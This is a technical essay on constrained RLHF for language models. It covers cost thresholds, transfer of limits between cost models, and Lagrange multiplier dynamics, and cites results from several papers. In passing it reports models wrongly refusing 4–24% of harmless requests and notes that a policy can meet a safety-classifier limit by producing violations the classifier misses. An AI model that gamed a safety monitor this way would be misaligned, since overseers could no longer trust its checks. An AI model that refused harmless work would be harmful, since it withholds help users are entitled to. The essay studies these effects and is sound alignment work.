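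The ceiling protects correct answers. A correct response of length $L$ above the budget scores $1-\lambda(L-B)/B$, while a wrong one within the budget scores 0. With a budget of 1,500 and a multiplier of 1, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens would score −0.67, so training would favour a short wrong answer over it. To rule this out for every length up to the maximum $L_{\max}$, Liu and colleagues set

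$$\Lambda=\frac{B}{L_{\max}-B},$$

which is 0.6 in this example. (In several runs with this budget they used a stricter ceiling of 0.3.) The price is that the budget is no longer strictly binding. If it is too tight for the model, the multiplier stops at the ceiling and the average length can stay above the budget.

Clipping can also lead to a worse policy than the best one within the budget. Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the algorithm, the loss of reward is at most $B/L_{\max}$. For a budget of 1,500 and a maximum of 4,000 this allows accuracy to fall by 37.5 percentage points, so the bound offers little reassurance. The measured losses were far smaller. These are averages over four maths benchmarks for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model:

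| Token budget | Average tokens in tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no budget | 5,176 | 51.1% |
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 50.3% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 49.1% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 48.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 47.1% |

Training with ordinary GRPO gave 48.4% accuracy with 3,484 tokens. The most accurate of the other length-control methods, ThinkPrune, reached 49.7% with 2,819.

During training, the average answer length settled near the budget, but in the tests it exceeded the budget by 23% to 64%. The tests allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 in training, and gave a lot of weight to hard problems. With a budget of 2,000, the model used 1,556 tokens on one benchmark and 3,976 on AIME, a difficult high-school competition. An average token budget holds only for a particular mix of prompts, so someone who sets it from the cost of running the model should train on prompts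 similar to those that users will send.

### Requiring every response to pass

Many useful checks require judgement, unlike counting tokens. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) describes CGPO, a method from Meta that used both kinds of check before Constrained GRPO did. CGPO used simple programs to compare maths answers with the known solution, run code on tests and check more than 30 kinds of precise instruction, such as answering in two paragraphs. It used language models to judge whether a response contradicted verified facts, refused a harmless request or broke safety rules. The safety judge was Llama Guard 2, an openly available classifier.

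CGPO requires responses to pass all the checks for their task with probability 1, so there is no rate to choose. It also does without Lagrange multipliers. In one version, a response that fails any check gets a reward of 0, and a response $y$ that passes gets

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)\big),$$

where $\bar y$ is a baseline response to the same prompt. The subtraction cancels the reward model's offset, and the result is always positive, so every passing response scores higher than every failing one.

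The checks made a large difference when Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, this version of CGPO solved 76% of problems without worked examples in the prompt. PPO with a reward model and no checks solved 0.6%, down from 15% at the start of the run. Without the checks, CGPO's programming scores also fell sharply after about 180 steps.

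Requiring the constraints to hold with probability 1 did not produce perfect compliance. Xu and colleagues tested three versions of CGPO that used the same checks but different training algorithms. The first gave unsafe responses to 5% of adversarial prompts and wrongly refused 4% of harmless requests. These rates were 2% and 12% for the second version, 1% and 24% for the third, and 3% and 16% for the starting model. The constraints did not set the balance between safety and needless refusals, so it depended on the training algorithm. A developer could choose that balance by setting an explicit limit on each rate.

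### Errors behind a pass rate

A safety classifier usually reaches its verdict by applying a cut-off to a score, so developers still have to choose where on that score's scale violations begin. The classifier's errors also change what a threshold means. Suppose it catches 80% of real violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses. If 5% of responses are violations, it flags 5.9% of all responses. If there are no violations, it still flags 2%, so avoiding violations is not enough to meet a limit of 1%. The policy can meet that limit only by avoiding the kinds of acceptable response that the classifier flags, or by producing violations that it misses. Developers should therefore measure both error rates before choosing a limit and again after training.

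Yes/no costs also give the policy less to learn from. If 1% of responses fail independently, 85% of groups of 16 responses contain no failures, and the constraint has no effect on training for those prompts. Failures are likely to cluster on certain prompts, which leaves even more groups without one. As with safe/harmful labels, a response that barely fails counts the same as a serious violation.

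LACONIC suggests a way around this, because it measures the violation with one quantity and trains the policy on another. A developer could update the multiplier using the failure rate and train the policy on a cost model's graded score. The threshold would still be a rate, but the theory would no longer guarantee the best policy at that rate.

### Confidence in an average cost

Any rate or average measured on a sample may differ from the true one. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by setting some prompts aside for a final safety test. They first train the policy under a stricter version of the cost limit, to make it likely to pass. They then score the trained model's responses to the $m$ test prompts and accept the model only if

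$$\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\le\tau,$$

where $\bar c$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the costs, $\tau$ is the limit, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. Otherwise the procedure returns no model. The chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses.

The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that there are enough test prompts for the sample average to be roughly normally distributed. It covers only the cost model's average score, which may not reflect harm. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety-label terms that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF, so their limit of 0 has no definite relation to harm. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, a test with 4,000 prompts and 90% confidence requires the sample average to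 be only about 0.1 below the limit. An error of one point in the position of zero would be about ten times as large as that margin.

In 30 trials with a limit of 0 and $\delta=0.1$, the procedure never returned a model that violated the limit. This is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 9.5%, so it only just supports the 10% bound. Every model passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would reject a bad one. In single runs with stricter limits, the method met every limit down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 rated the new method's responses more harmless on 46% of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29%, with the rest tied.

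The same test would work with yes/no costs, and the guarantee would then apply to the failure rate. With a limit of 1%, 90% confidence and 4,000 test prompts, a model could fail the check on up to 32 prompts and still pass the test. The result would no longer depend on where the zero of a cost model lies, though the checker's accuracy would still affect it.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

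*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, from the same research group, compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Write $Q(q)$ for the cost that a share $q$ of responses does not exceed. The constraint used in training is

$$\int_0^1\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa.$$

If the policy is no worse than the reference model at any $q$, its average cost is lower by at least $\kappa$. But the formula leaves out every $q$ where the policy is worse. If the lower-cost half of the distribution improves by 20 points and the higher-cost half gets worse by 15, the left side is 10, and the policy meets a threshold of 10 even though its high-cost tail is worse. The paper reports that the omitted part typically shrinks towards zero during training, but the constraint doesn't ensure this. Another version gives more weight to the highest-cost responses.

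Comparing two distributions removes a constant offset but not one that varies between prompts. Suppose the reference model's costs on two prompts are both 0, and training changes them to −4 and +4. The formula gives 2. If the cost model subtracted 4 from every cost on the second prompt, the reference costs would be 0 and −4 and the trained costs −4 and 0. The formula would then give 0 because the two distributions would be identical, even though the responses hadn't changed. Such offsets matter here because the researchers again trained the cost model only on comparisons. They don't affect the average improvement over the reference model.

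They set $\kappa$ to 10 and limited Safe RLHF's average cost to −10, since the starting model's average cost was about 0. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, compared with 92% for the unweighted version and 97% for a version that considers only the costliest responses. GPT-4o mini compared responses to adversarial prompts from HarmBench, which none of the models had seen in training. The costliest-responses version beat Safe RLHF 29% to 25%, with the rest tied, and the unweighted version lost to it 38% to 40%. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between random seeds, so any advantage over an average limit on these prompts is modest at most.

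### A guarantee based on known answers

Some constraints use questions with known answers instead of learned costs. In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) train a small network to manage a cheap language model and an expensive one, GPT-4o. In each of up to four rounds, the network can accept the cheap model's answer, accept GPT-4o's correction or continue. It can take several of these actions at once, so it returns a set of answers. The network is trained to spend as little as possible while including the right answer in the set at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

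The network takes every action whose probability is at or above a cut-off. Si and colleagues adjust this cut-off during training, then set its final value using 200 held-out questions with known answers, a technique called conformal prediction. The network's probabilities don't need to be accurate, because those answers show how often each cut-off succeeds. The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble those 200.

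The success rate can overstate how often the sets contain the right answer, because it also counts questions for which neither language model ever produces it. If that happened on 20% of questions, a 90% success rate would mean that only 70% of the sets contained the right answer. When a set contains several answers, the user also has to choose among them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the method met the 90% target with an average of 2.35 answers per question and cost 6.6 cents for the whole test. The test cost 7.8 cents when training left out conformal prediction and the cut-off was set only afterwards.

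Si and colleagues left the language models unchanged, but a developer could apply the same idea to a model trained with RLHF. This would require prompts with verifiable outcomes, which are easy to find for maths and programming but much harder for open-ended advice.

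## Whether a reported threshold can be reused with another reward model

Developers can copy a token budget or a failure rate from another project, but most published thresholds are limits on learned scores, which may not transfer to another model. Suppose a paper reports good results with a cost limit of −3, and a developer applies that limit to a newly trained cost model. Training on comparisons doesn't determine a model's offset, so −3 may be stricter or looser on the new model's scores than it was in the paper.

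### The same limit on shifted and rescaled costs

In the earlier example, response A has reward 2 and cost +1, response B has reward 0 and cost −1, and a cost limit of 0 makes the policy choose A half the time. Adding 1 to both costs, or subtracting 1 from both, leaves the gap between them at 2. All three sets of costs therefore predict that annotators will judge A more harmful 88% of the time, so comparisons between A and B cannot distinguish them, however many are collected. The last row of the table doubles both costs instead.

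| Cost of A | Cost of B | Probability of A under a limit of 0 | Multiplier | Probability of A with the multiplier fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 | no finite value | 0.50 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

When the costs are +2 and 0, any use of A puts the average above the limit, so the policy must never choose it. No finite multiplier reduces the probability of A to zero, so the update rule keeps raising the multiplier, but more and more slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier reaches about 4 after 1,000 updates, and the policy still chooses A with a probability of 0.25%. When the costs are 0 and −2, every policy meets the limit, so the constraint has no effect.

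These shifts change what a threshold allows, but they don't change the policy under a fixed multiplier, because the odds of choosing A are $e^{2-\lambda(c_A-c_B)}$ and depend only on the gap between the costs. A change of scale affects both methods. Doubling the costs halves the multiplier needed for the same policy, so a developer who kept it at 1 would see the probability of A fall to 12%. Doubling also changes what any limit other than 0 allows. For example, a limit of −0.5 allows A 25% of the time with the original costs and 37.5% of the time with the doubled ones.

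In principle, comparisons determine a reward model's scale, because a score gap of 2 predicts that the higher-scoring response will be preferred 88% of the time, while a gap of 4 predicts 98%. In practice, the scale also depends on how the model was trained. Coste and colleagues trained reward models on a gold model's labels, both unaltered and with 25% flipped. If the unaltered labels always favor the same response in a pair, the best-fitting score gap has no upper limit, but flipping a quarter of them reduces it to $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

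The step size for the multiplier also depends on the scale of the costs. Huang and colleagues show that the curvature of the dual function is the variance of the safety scores within each prompt, divided by $\beta$, so doubling the scores quadruples the curvature. In the example, a step size of 0.1 removes about 10% of the multiplier's remaining error at each update near the solution. With costs five times as large, each update would overshoot the solution by about 1.5 times the remaining error, so the multiplier would never settle. A developer who multiplies all costs by $a$ should divide the step size by $a^2$.

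### Why the mix of prompts matters

Training on comparisons leaves a cost model with a separate offset for every prompt, whereas a single constant offset would be easy to measure and correct. The same limit on the same cost model can therefore become stricter or looser when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose the model's scores are 4 too low on everyday prompts and 2 too high on adversarial ones. With equal numbers of each, the average offset is −1, so a limit of 0 allows a true average cost of up to +1. If 80% of the prompts are everyday ones, the limit allows up to +2.8. If only 20% are, the true average must be −0.8 or lower.

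Safety labels remove much of this problem by giving zero a meaning on every prompt, but the effect of a limit on average cost still depends on the mix of prompts. In PKU-Alignment's usage example for its v1.0 Safe RLHF cost model, a user writes "hello", the assistant offers to help, and the reply gets a cost of −10.75. If 28% of the prompts were greetings like this one, the policy could meet a limit of −3 with an average cost of 0 on all the others.

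A limit on each response is harder to reuse than a limit on the average. Suppose two equally common prompts both have the responses A and B, and 1 is added to the costs on one prompt and subtracted on the other. The offsets average to zero, so an average limit of 0 still makes the policy choose A half the time on each prompt. A limit of 0 on every response rules out A on both prompts under the original costs, but under the shifted costs it permits A on one of them, where the policy chooses it 88% of the time. A developer can correct an average limit by adding one constant, but a limit on each response needs the right offset for every prompt. The rectified costs of Peng and colleagues and Meta's cut-off for Llama 2 have the same problem.

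### The three limits in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues limited the average cost to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the second and third. Each round had its own cost model, so the limit of −3 was not necessarily stricter than 0, or equally strict in both later rounds. They also changed the mix of prompts every round and used the previous round's trained model as the new reference model.

The first limit is the easiest to interpret because the labels place zero at the border between safe and harmful. What −3 means also depends on the model's scale. The penalty on squared costs in the later two rounds compressed that scale, so an average of −3 was probably stricter under those models than it would have been under the first. The second and third models may have similar scales because they had the same penalty, but they were trained on different responses, so their limits of −3 may not require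 the same level of safety.

Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" cost model on equal amounts of data from all three rounds and used it to compare Alpaca-7B with the three trained models on a common scale. They could not have used it to set the limits during training, because the data for later rounds did not exist yet.

### Limits from later papers

Several later papers use the released Safe RLHF cost models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) trains a policy directly on helpfulness and harm comparisons and uses the unified cost model to adjust the multiplier. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cost model to test a general algorithm on a language model with only 70 million parameters. The table lists their limits and others, each with the model that produced the scores.

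| Work | Cost model | Requirement for the average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, round 1 | Safe RLHF v1.0 | At most 0 |
| Dai and colleagues, round 2 | Safe RLHF, round 2 | At most −3 |
| Dai and colleagues, round 3 | Safe RLHF, round 3 | At most −3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Safe RLHF v1.0, sign flipped | Between 1.4 above and 5.4 below the reference model's |
| Du and colleagues | Safe RLHF unified | At most 1.495 |
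| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Safe RLHF unified | At most 0 |
| Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues | Their own, from comparisons only | At most 0, and stricter limits down to −12 |
| *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, for its Safe RLHF baseline | Its own, from comparisons only | At most −10 |

The two limits on the unified model are directly comparable because both papers also take their prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The looser limit is 1.495. If the cost model's probabilities are right, annotators would call a response with that cost harmful 82% of the time. Du and colleagues chose the number because it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness well in their tests, and Liu, Wu and colleagues were testing whether their algorithm converges, so other projects have little reason to reuse either limit.

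Huang and colleagues' margins can be compared with the first Safe RLHF limit if the reference model's average cost on the same prompts is known. If that cost was 6.24, as Peng and colleagues found for Alpaca-7B, a limit of 0 would require a larger margin than any Huang and colleagues tried. The other limits in the table have no known relation to one another. Du and colleagues call both their own 1.495 and the −3 from Safe RLHF's third round a "threshold" and list them in neighbouring tables, but the difference of about 4.5 does not show how much stricter the Safe RLHF limit was.

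Du and colleagues also tried other limits on the unified model's scores and evaluated the resulting policies with the v1.0 models:

| Limit on the unified model's average cost | Average v1.0 cost | Average v1.0 reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

The table doesn't show how to convert limits between the two cost models. If the policies had settled at their limits and the models differed only in offset and scale, equal increases in the limit would raise the v1.0 cost by equal amounts. Instead, raising the limit by 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, raised the v1.0 cost by 1.49, while the next increase of 0.1 raised it by only 1.09. The runs lasted just 20 training steps, so the policies had probably not settled at their limits. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Du and colleagues describe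 the adaptive version as an improvement, but a fixed multiplier of 3 gave a cost of −10.60 and a reward of 0.14, both better than the results with the chosen limit of 1.495.

### How far scores move between models

A better comparison scores the same response with two models. PKU-Alignment's usage examples for the v1.0 and unified cost models contain the same greeting, which v1.0 scores at −10.75 and the unified model at −7.66. The difference of 3.09 is larger than the gap between Safe RLHF's limits of 0 and −3.

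A developer cannot tell from one response scored by both models whether the offset or the scale has changed. A limit of −3 on the v1.0 scores corresponds to about +0.09 on the unified scores if only the offset differs, but to −2.14 if only the scale differs. The developer would need at least a second response, and preferably many, to choose between these explanations.

Reward models without safety labels have even less to fix the zero point of their scores. In an example reproduced in the documentation of PaddleNLP, a software library, the v1.0 reward model gives a reply to "hello" a helpfulness score of −11.44. Only comparison with other replies to "hello" could show whether that reply is unhelpful. The penalty on squared scores that Dai and colleagues added to the reward model from the second round on does fix the zero point, because for any given score differences, the penalty is smallest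 when the scores for each prompt average zero. But a score of zero then represents the average training response to that prompt, so its meaning changes when developers collect responses from a better policy.

A proxy point found for one reward model may be wrong for another, even if both were trained on the same data and their average scores match. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. The models' validation losses differed slightly, but this did not predict which ones would lead to overoptimization. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the model with the highest loss caused none, while others with lower losses did.

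Their ensemble results give indirect evidence about offsets. Scoring each response by the lowest of the five scores works only if the models' offsets are similar. If one model scored every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, it would nearly always supply the lowest score, and the ensemble would rank the responses as that model does. In the best-of-$n$ test with 25% of labels flipped, the lowest-score rule won about 58% of comparisons against the single models. Averaging, whose rankings offsets cannot change, did roughly the same. So either the models trained from different seeds had similar offsets or the researchers had put the scores on a common scale beforehand. This is weak evidence about models with different data or different base networks.

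### Converting a threshold

A developer who has both cost models can estimate the change by scoring the same sample of the reference model's responses with each. Let $m$ and $m'$ be the average old and new costs. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the typical standard deviations within a prompt, found by averaging the variance over prompts and taking the square root. If the new costs are $c'(x,y)=a\,c(x,y)+f(x)$ with $a>0$, then a limit $\theta$ and multiplier $\lambda$ become

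$$\theta' = m' + \frac{s'}{s}\,(\theta-m), \qquad \lambda'=\frac{s}{s'}\,\lambda.$$

In the two-response example, $m=0$ and $s=1$. Doubling the costs and adding 3 gives A a cost of 5 and B a cost of 1, so $m'=3$ and $s'=2$. A limit of −0.5 becomes $3+2\times(-0.5)=2$. The new average cost is $1+4p$, where $p$ is the probability of A, so the limit again gives $p=0.25$. The multiplier falls from 1.55 to 0.77.

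The spread must be measured within prompts, because the overall spread also includes differences between the prompts' offsets. Suppose a new model adds 4 to both costs on one prompt and subtracts 4 from both on another. The spread within each prompt is still 1, but the overall standard deviation is 4.12. Scaling by the overall figure would change the limit from −0.5 to −2.06, which can't be met because the lowest possible average is −1.

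Other ways of carrying over a threshold make different assumptions:

| What the developer keeps | Changes in the scores it allows | What else must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The margin over the reference model | A separate offset for each prompt | Reference model and prompts |
| The margin divided by the spread within prompts | A separate offset for each prompt and one change of scale | Reference model and prompts |
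| The percentile among the reference model's scores | Any increasing function, for limits on single responses; one offset and one change of scale, for averages | Reference model and prompts |
| The probability that annotators call a response harmful | One offset and one change of scale | Labelling rules, and prompts for an average limit |

Matching percentiles can fail to carry a threshold over to another reward model when the constraint is on average cost. Stretching or compressing the scores preserves their order but can change where the average falls in that order. Suppose a policy's costs are −4 half the time and +2 otherwise, so that it just meets an average limit of −1. If a new model compresses −4 to −2 and leaves −1 and +2 unchanged, percentile matching keeps the limit at −1, but the policy's average rises to 0 and violates it. A stronger penalty on squared costs could produce this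 kind of compression.

The last method in the table requires a fixed set of responses labelled safe or harmful. The developer uses these to fit a logistic curve for each cost model, which gives the log-odds of a harmful label at every cost. The new limit is the cost whose log-odds on the new curve match those of the old limit on the old curve. For example, if the old curve is $c$ and the new one is $0.5c'-1$, a limit of −3 becomes −4. Both curves use the same responses, so the balance of safe and harmful labels affects them equally. This method does not need the old reference model, so it is the most practical choice when two projects start from different language models.

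In their theory, Du and colleagues go further and measure cost from people's judgements alone. Several annotators say whether each sampled response is unsafe, and the response's cost is the log-odds of the share who say yes. If 30% do, the cost is $\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or −0.85. A limit on this quantity keeps its meaning whatever reward models the developer uses, as long as the annotators follow the same rules. But measuring low costs takes many annotators. A cost of −3 corresponds to about 5% of them saying yes, and with ten annotators the smallest share above zero is 10%. If nobody says yes, the estimate is negative infinity. Du and colleagues considered this method too expensive during training, so they used the unified cost model.

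### When the conversion fails

The formula assumes that the two reward models differ only in offset and scale. This may appear true on the reference model's responses but fail on the responses that training will make more likely. Suppose the reference model answers A 49.5% of the time, answers B 49.5% of the time, and refuses the other 1%. Both reward models give A a cost of +1 and B a cost of −1, but the old one gives the refusal a cost of −3 and the new one gives it −1.

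The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.98 on the reference model's responses, and the formula converts a limit of −2 into −1.91. A policy can reach −2 under the old model by refusing half the time and choosing B otherwise. But no response has a cost below −1 under the new model, so the converted limit is infeasible despite the high correlation, and its multiplier will grow without bound.

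Using the new model to score some responses from a policy trained under the old limit would have exposed the problem, because none of them gets a cost below −1. More generally, the average cost of those responses under the new model is a limit that at least one known policy can meet, however the two scales are related. This average is a useful check on a converted limit, though it includes any errors the new model makes on those responses.

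### What a paper should report

To make a limit reusable, a paper needs to name the exact cost model and version and report any rescaling of its output. It should give the direction of the limit, since Dai and colleagues' $d=3$ means a limit of −3, and Huang and colleagues flip the sign of the same project's scores. It should also state whether the limit applies to single responses or to an average, and which prompts it covers.

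Whether a threshold can be reused also depends on the sampling settings, because the same policy can have different average costs under different settings. Dai and colleagues trained with a temperature of 1.2, which makes responses more varied, but compared the finished models using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

The reference model's average cost and its spread within prompts would let readers apply the conversion formula. The trained policy's average cost and final multiplier would show whether training reached the limit and whether the limit had any effect. A few thousand responses from both models, with their prompts, scores and, where possible, safety labels, would be most useful. Anyone with a new cost model could score the responses and convert the limit by any of these methods.

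Multipliers need similar care. Huang and colleagues keep the weight on the KL penalty at $\beta$ whatever the multiplier is. Dai and colleagues put half of the KL penalty in the reward and half in the cost, so that its total weight relative to the reward is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}(1+\lambda).$$

The two versions are equivalent at $\lambda=1$, but at $\lambda=3$ the KL penalty has twice the weight in Safe RLHF that it has in the other version. Even with identical reward and cost models, copying a multiplier of 3 from one method to the other would produce a different policy.

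## Whether the multiplier brings training to the threshold

The finished model may violate even a correctly converted limit. The multiplier has to reach the right value, the policy has to adjust to it, and both have to be near the solution when training stops.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

As long as the multiplier in the basic update stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all past violations. It therefore rises while the average cost is above the limit, peaks when the cost reaches the limit, and comes down only after the cost has spent some time below it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, call this integral control, the engineering term for control that responds to accumulated error. In their experiments with simulated robots, the cost and the multiplier rose and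 fell a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

In the example with two responses, the multiplier settled smoothly because the policy was fully re-optimized after each update. Real training takes only a small policy step between updates, so the policy lags behind the multiplier. A linear model shows the effect. Let $x$ be the violation (average cost minus limit) and $\lambda^*$ the right multiplier, and measure time in updates:

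$$x' = -a(\lambda-\lambda^*) - kx, \qquad \lambda' = bx.$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the policy's response to the multiplier, $b$ is the multiplier's step size, and $k$ is the rate at which a violation would shrink if the multiplier were already right. Differentiating the equation for $x'$ and substituting $\lambda'=bx$ gives

$$x'' + kx' + abx = 0.$$

A weight on a spring with friction obeys the same equation. It oscillates if the damping ratio, $k/(2\sqrt{ab})$, is below 1.

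Suppose $a=1$ and $k=0.1$, and the multiplier starts 0.1 too low, with the policy settled at a violation of 1. With $b=0.04$, the cost reaches the limit after about 9 updates, but by then the multiplier is 0.12 too high, so the cost keeps falling to 0.44 below the limit before it rises again.

| Step size $b$ | Damping ratio | Furthest below the limit | Violation after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
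| 0.0025 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.08 |

The smallest step size avoids oscillation, but a run of 50 updates would end with 29% of the original violation remaining. The multiplier can rise only by accumulating violations, and a rise of 0.1 requires a net total violation of $0.1/b$, which is 2.5 with the largest step size in the table and 40 with the smallest.

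A larger step size can make the violations smaller. If the policy starts exactly at the limit and the multiplier is 0.1 too low, the violation peaks at 0.74 with $b=0.0025$ but only 0.36 with $b=0.04$. When Stooke and colleagues increased the step size for a simulated four-legged robot, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared. But the robot earned less reward, because the multiplier was reacting to noise and jumping between extremes.

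In language-model training, the KL penalty provides some of the damping by pulling the policy towards a definite optimum for each multiplier. A weak penalty makes that optimum very sensitive to the multiplier. In the two-response example with $\beta=1$, raising the multiplier from 0.95 to 1.05 lowers the optimal policy's probability of A from 52% to 48%. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in Safe RLHF, the same change lowers it from 73% to 27%.

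### The average over training and the last model

Many convergence theorems for this kind of training apply to the average of all the policies it produces, but developers release the last one. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference. If a policy's cost swings between 4 above the limit and 4 below it, the average over training meets the limit, but the last policy could be anywhere in that range.

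Du and colleagues prove their guarantee for a policy drawn at random from all the training rounds, so it doesn't cover the policy from the final round. To use this average policy, a developer would have to keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each prompt. One part of the error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving that part takes four times as many rounds.

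Averaging the parameters of the checkpoints is easier, but it produces a different policy. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues showed this in a toy problem where an agent earned reward for one of two actions but was allowed to choose it at most half the time. When the policy was a table of probabilities, the average policy converged while the last one kept oscillating. When the policy was a neural network, averaging the parameters no longer worked.

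*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives a small example in which the policy's oscillations around the solution grow. One player adjusts $x$ to maximise $xy$ while the other adjusts $y$ to minimise it. The solution is $x=y=0$, but with step size $\alpha$, each simultaneous update multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the distance doubles about every 139 updates.

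This example has no equivalent of the KL penalty, so it corresponds to $k=0$ in the linear model. With some damping and simultaneous updates, the oscillation grows only if $ab$ exceeds $k$, which in the numerical example requires a step size above 0.1. So the last policy can converge in RLHF if the multiplier moves slowly enough, but nobody knows $a$ and $k$ for a real language model in advance, and both change during training.

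### Why intermediate thresholds are the hardest

Moskovitz and colleagues show one run of All-PPO, the method that maximises both dialogue scores while keeping each below its proxy point. The multipliers swung across most of their range. The intent score varied between roughly 0.25 and 0.65, although its limit was 0.48. The researchers state that these oscillations are worse when a threshold is neither high nor low relative to the score's range, and that averaging over runs can hide them.

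A single run of GPT-2 shows that the problem can occur with a language model, but not that intermediate thresholds cause it. The researchers cite *ReLOAD* as evidence for that. In its experiment, a simulated figure had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Training was steady when the limit was very low or very high. At limits in between, the figure alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but earned no reward for walking. The curves looked smooth when averaged over several runs.

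Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues also give an informal argument for the case where the average cost must lie between 0 and some maximum. If the limit is 0, the violation is never negative, so the multiplier never falls and the policy ends up minimising cost. If the limit is the maximum, the violation is never positive, so the multiplier falls to zero and cost stops affecting the policy. Only a limit in between lets the multiplier both rise and fall.

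The two-response example suggests another reason. When the multiplier changes slightly, the best policy's average cost changes in proportion to the variance of its costs divided by $\beta$. The variance is 1 at the intermediate limit of 0, where the policy chooses each response half the time, but only 0.19 at a limit of −0.9. The same small error in the multiplier therefore moves the average cost about five times as far at a limit of 0.

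Most useful thresholds are intermediate, since an extreme one chosen for stability would either have no effect or crowd out the main score. A proxy point, for instance, lies below the highest score that training can reach. Before the main run, a developer can find the range of the constrained score by training briefly on the main score alone and on the constrained score alone. If the threshold falls well inside that range, the multiplier's settings need more care.

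Setting the limit stricter than the real requirement also helps, because it allows for the remaining oscillation. If the cost still swings by 0.5 around the limit late in a trial run, a limit 0.5 stricter than the requirement would keep the peaks acceptable but reduce the reward somewhat. Alternatively, the developer can save several late checkpoints and choose one that meets the requirement on fresh prompts.

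### Responding to the current violation

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the basic update:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,x + K_I\,I + K_D\,\max(\Delta c,0)\big),$$

where $I$ is the accumulated violation, kept at or above zero, and $\Delta c$ is the latest change in average cost. This is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. The proportional term raises the multiplier while the cost is above the limit and drops away as soon as the cost reaches it. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is increasing, even if it is still below the limit. The integral term is still necessary because the other two fade to zero once the cost settles at the limit.

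In the linear model, the proportional term increases the damping from $k$ to $k+aK_P$. With $b=0.04$ and $K_P=0.3$, the damping ratio rises from 0.25 to 1. An initial violation of 1, as before, falls below 0.1 within 7 updates, and the cost then drops less than 0.03 below the limit. So the proportional term prevents most of the overshoot without a smaller step size.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. On one difficult task, proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 reduced most oscillations to noise level for integral gains above $10^{-4}$. Rewards stayed fairly high for integral gains up to about $10^{-1}$. This wide range of workable settings matters when each trial run takes a lot of compute.

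The researchers also deal with changes in reward scale. If every reward is ten times larger, the multiplier and all the gains must be too. They therefore multiply the cost's gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's. Training then followed nearly the same course whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. This might help a developer who often replaces reward models, though the adjusted multiplier no longer measures how much reward is lost by tightening the original limit.

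Other tests disagree about how much the extra terms help. The *Case Study* for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, reports large oscillations with the basic update on four simulated tasks and much smaller extremes with PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the two methods, even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, PID lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost that 1% of episodes exceeded rose from 64 to 83. All these tests used simulated robots or vehicles. *Pixelis* uses similar terms to control KL divergence, but a KL target is easier to regulate than the average score of a reward model, because the divergence can be computed directly from the policy's probabilities.

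### Bounded and logarithmic multipliers

In the dialogue experiments with GPT-2, Moskovitz and colleagues used simpler precautions. They passed each multiplier through a sigmoid function, which keeps its weight between 0 and 1. When the score had to hit the threshold exactly, they used tanh instead, which allows weights from −1 to 1. For $N$ constraints with weights $w_i$, the main objective gets a weight of $N-\sum_i w_i$.

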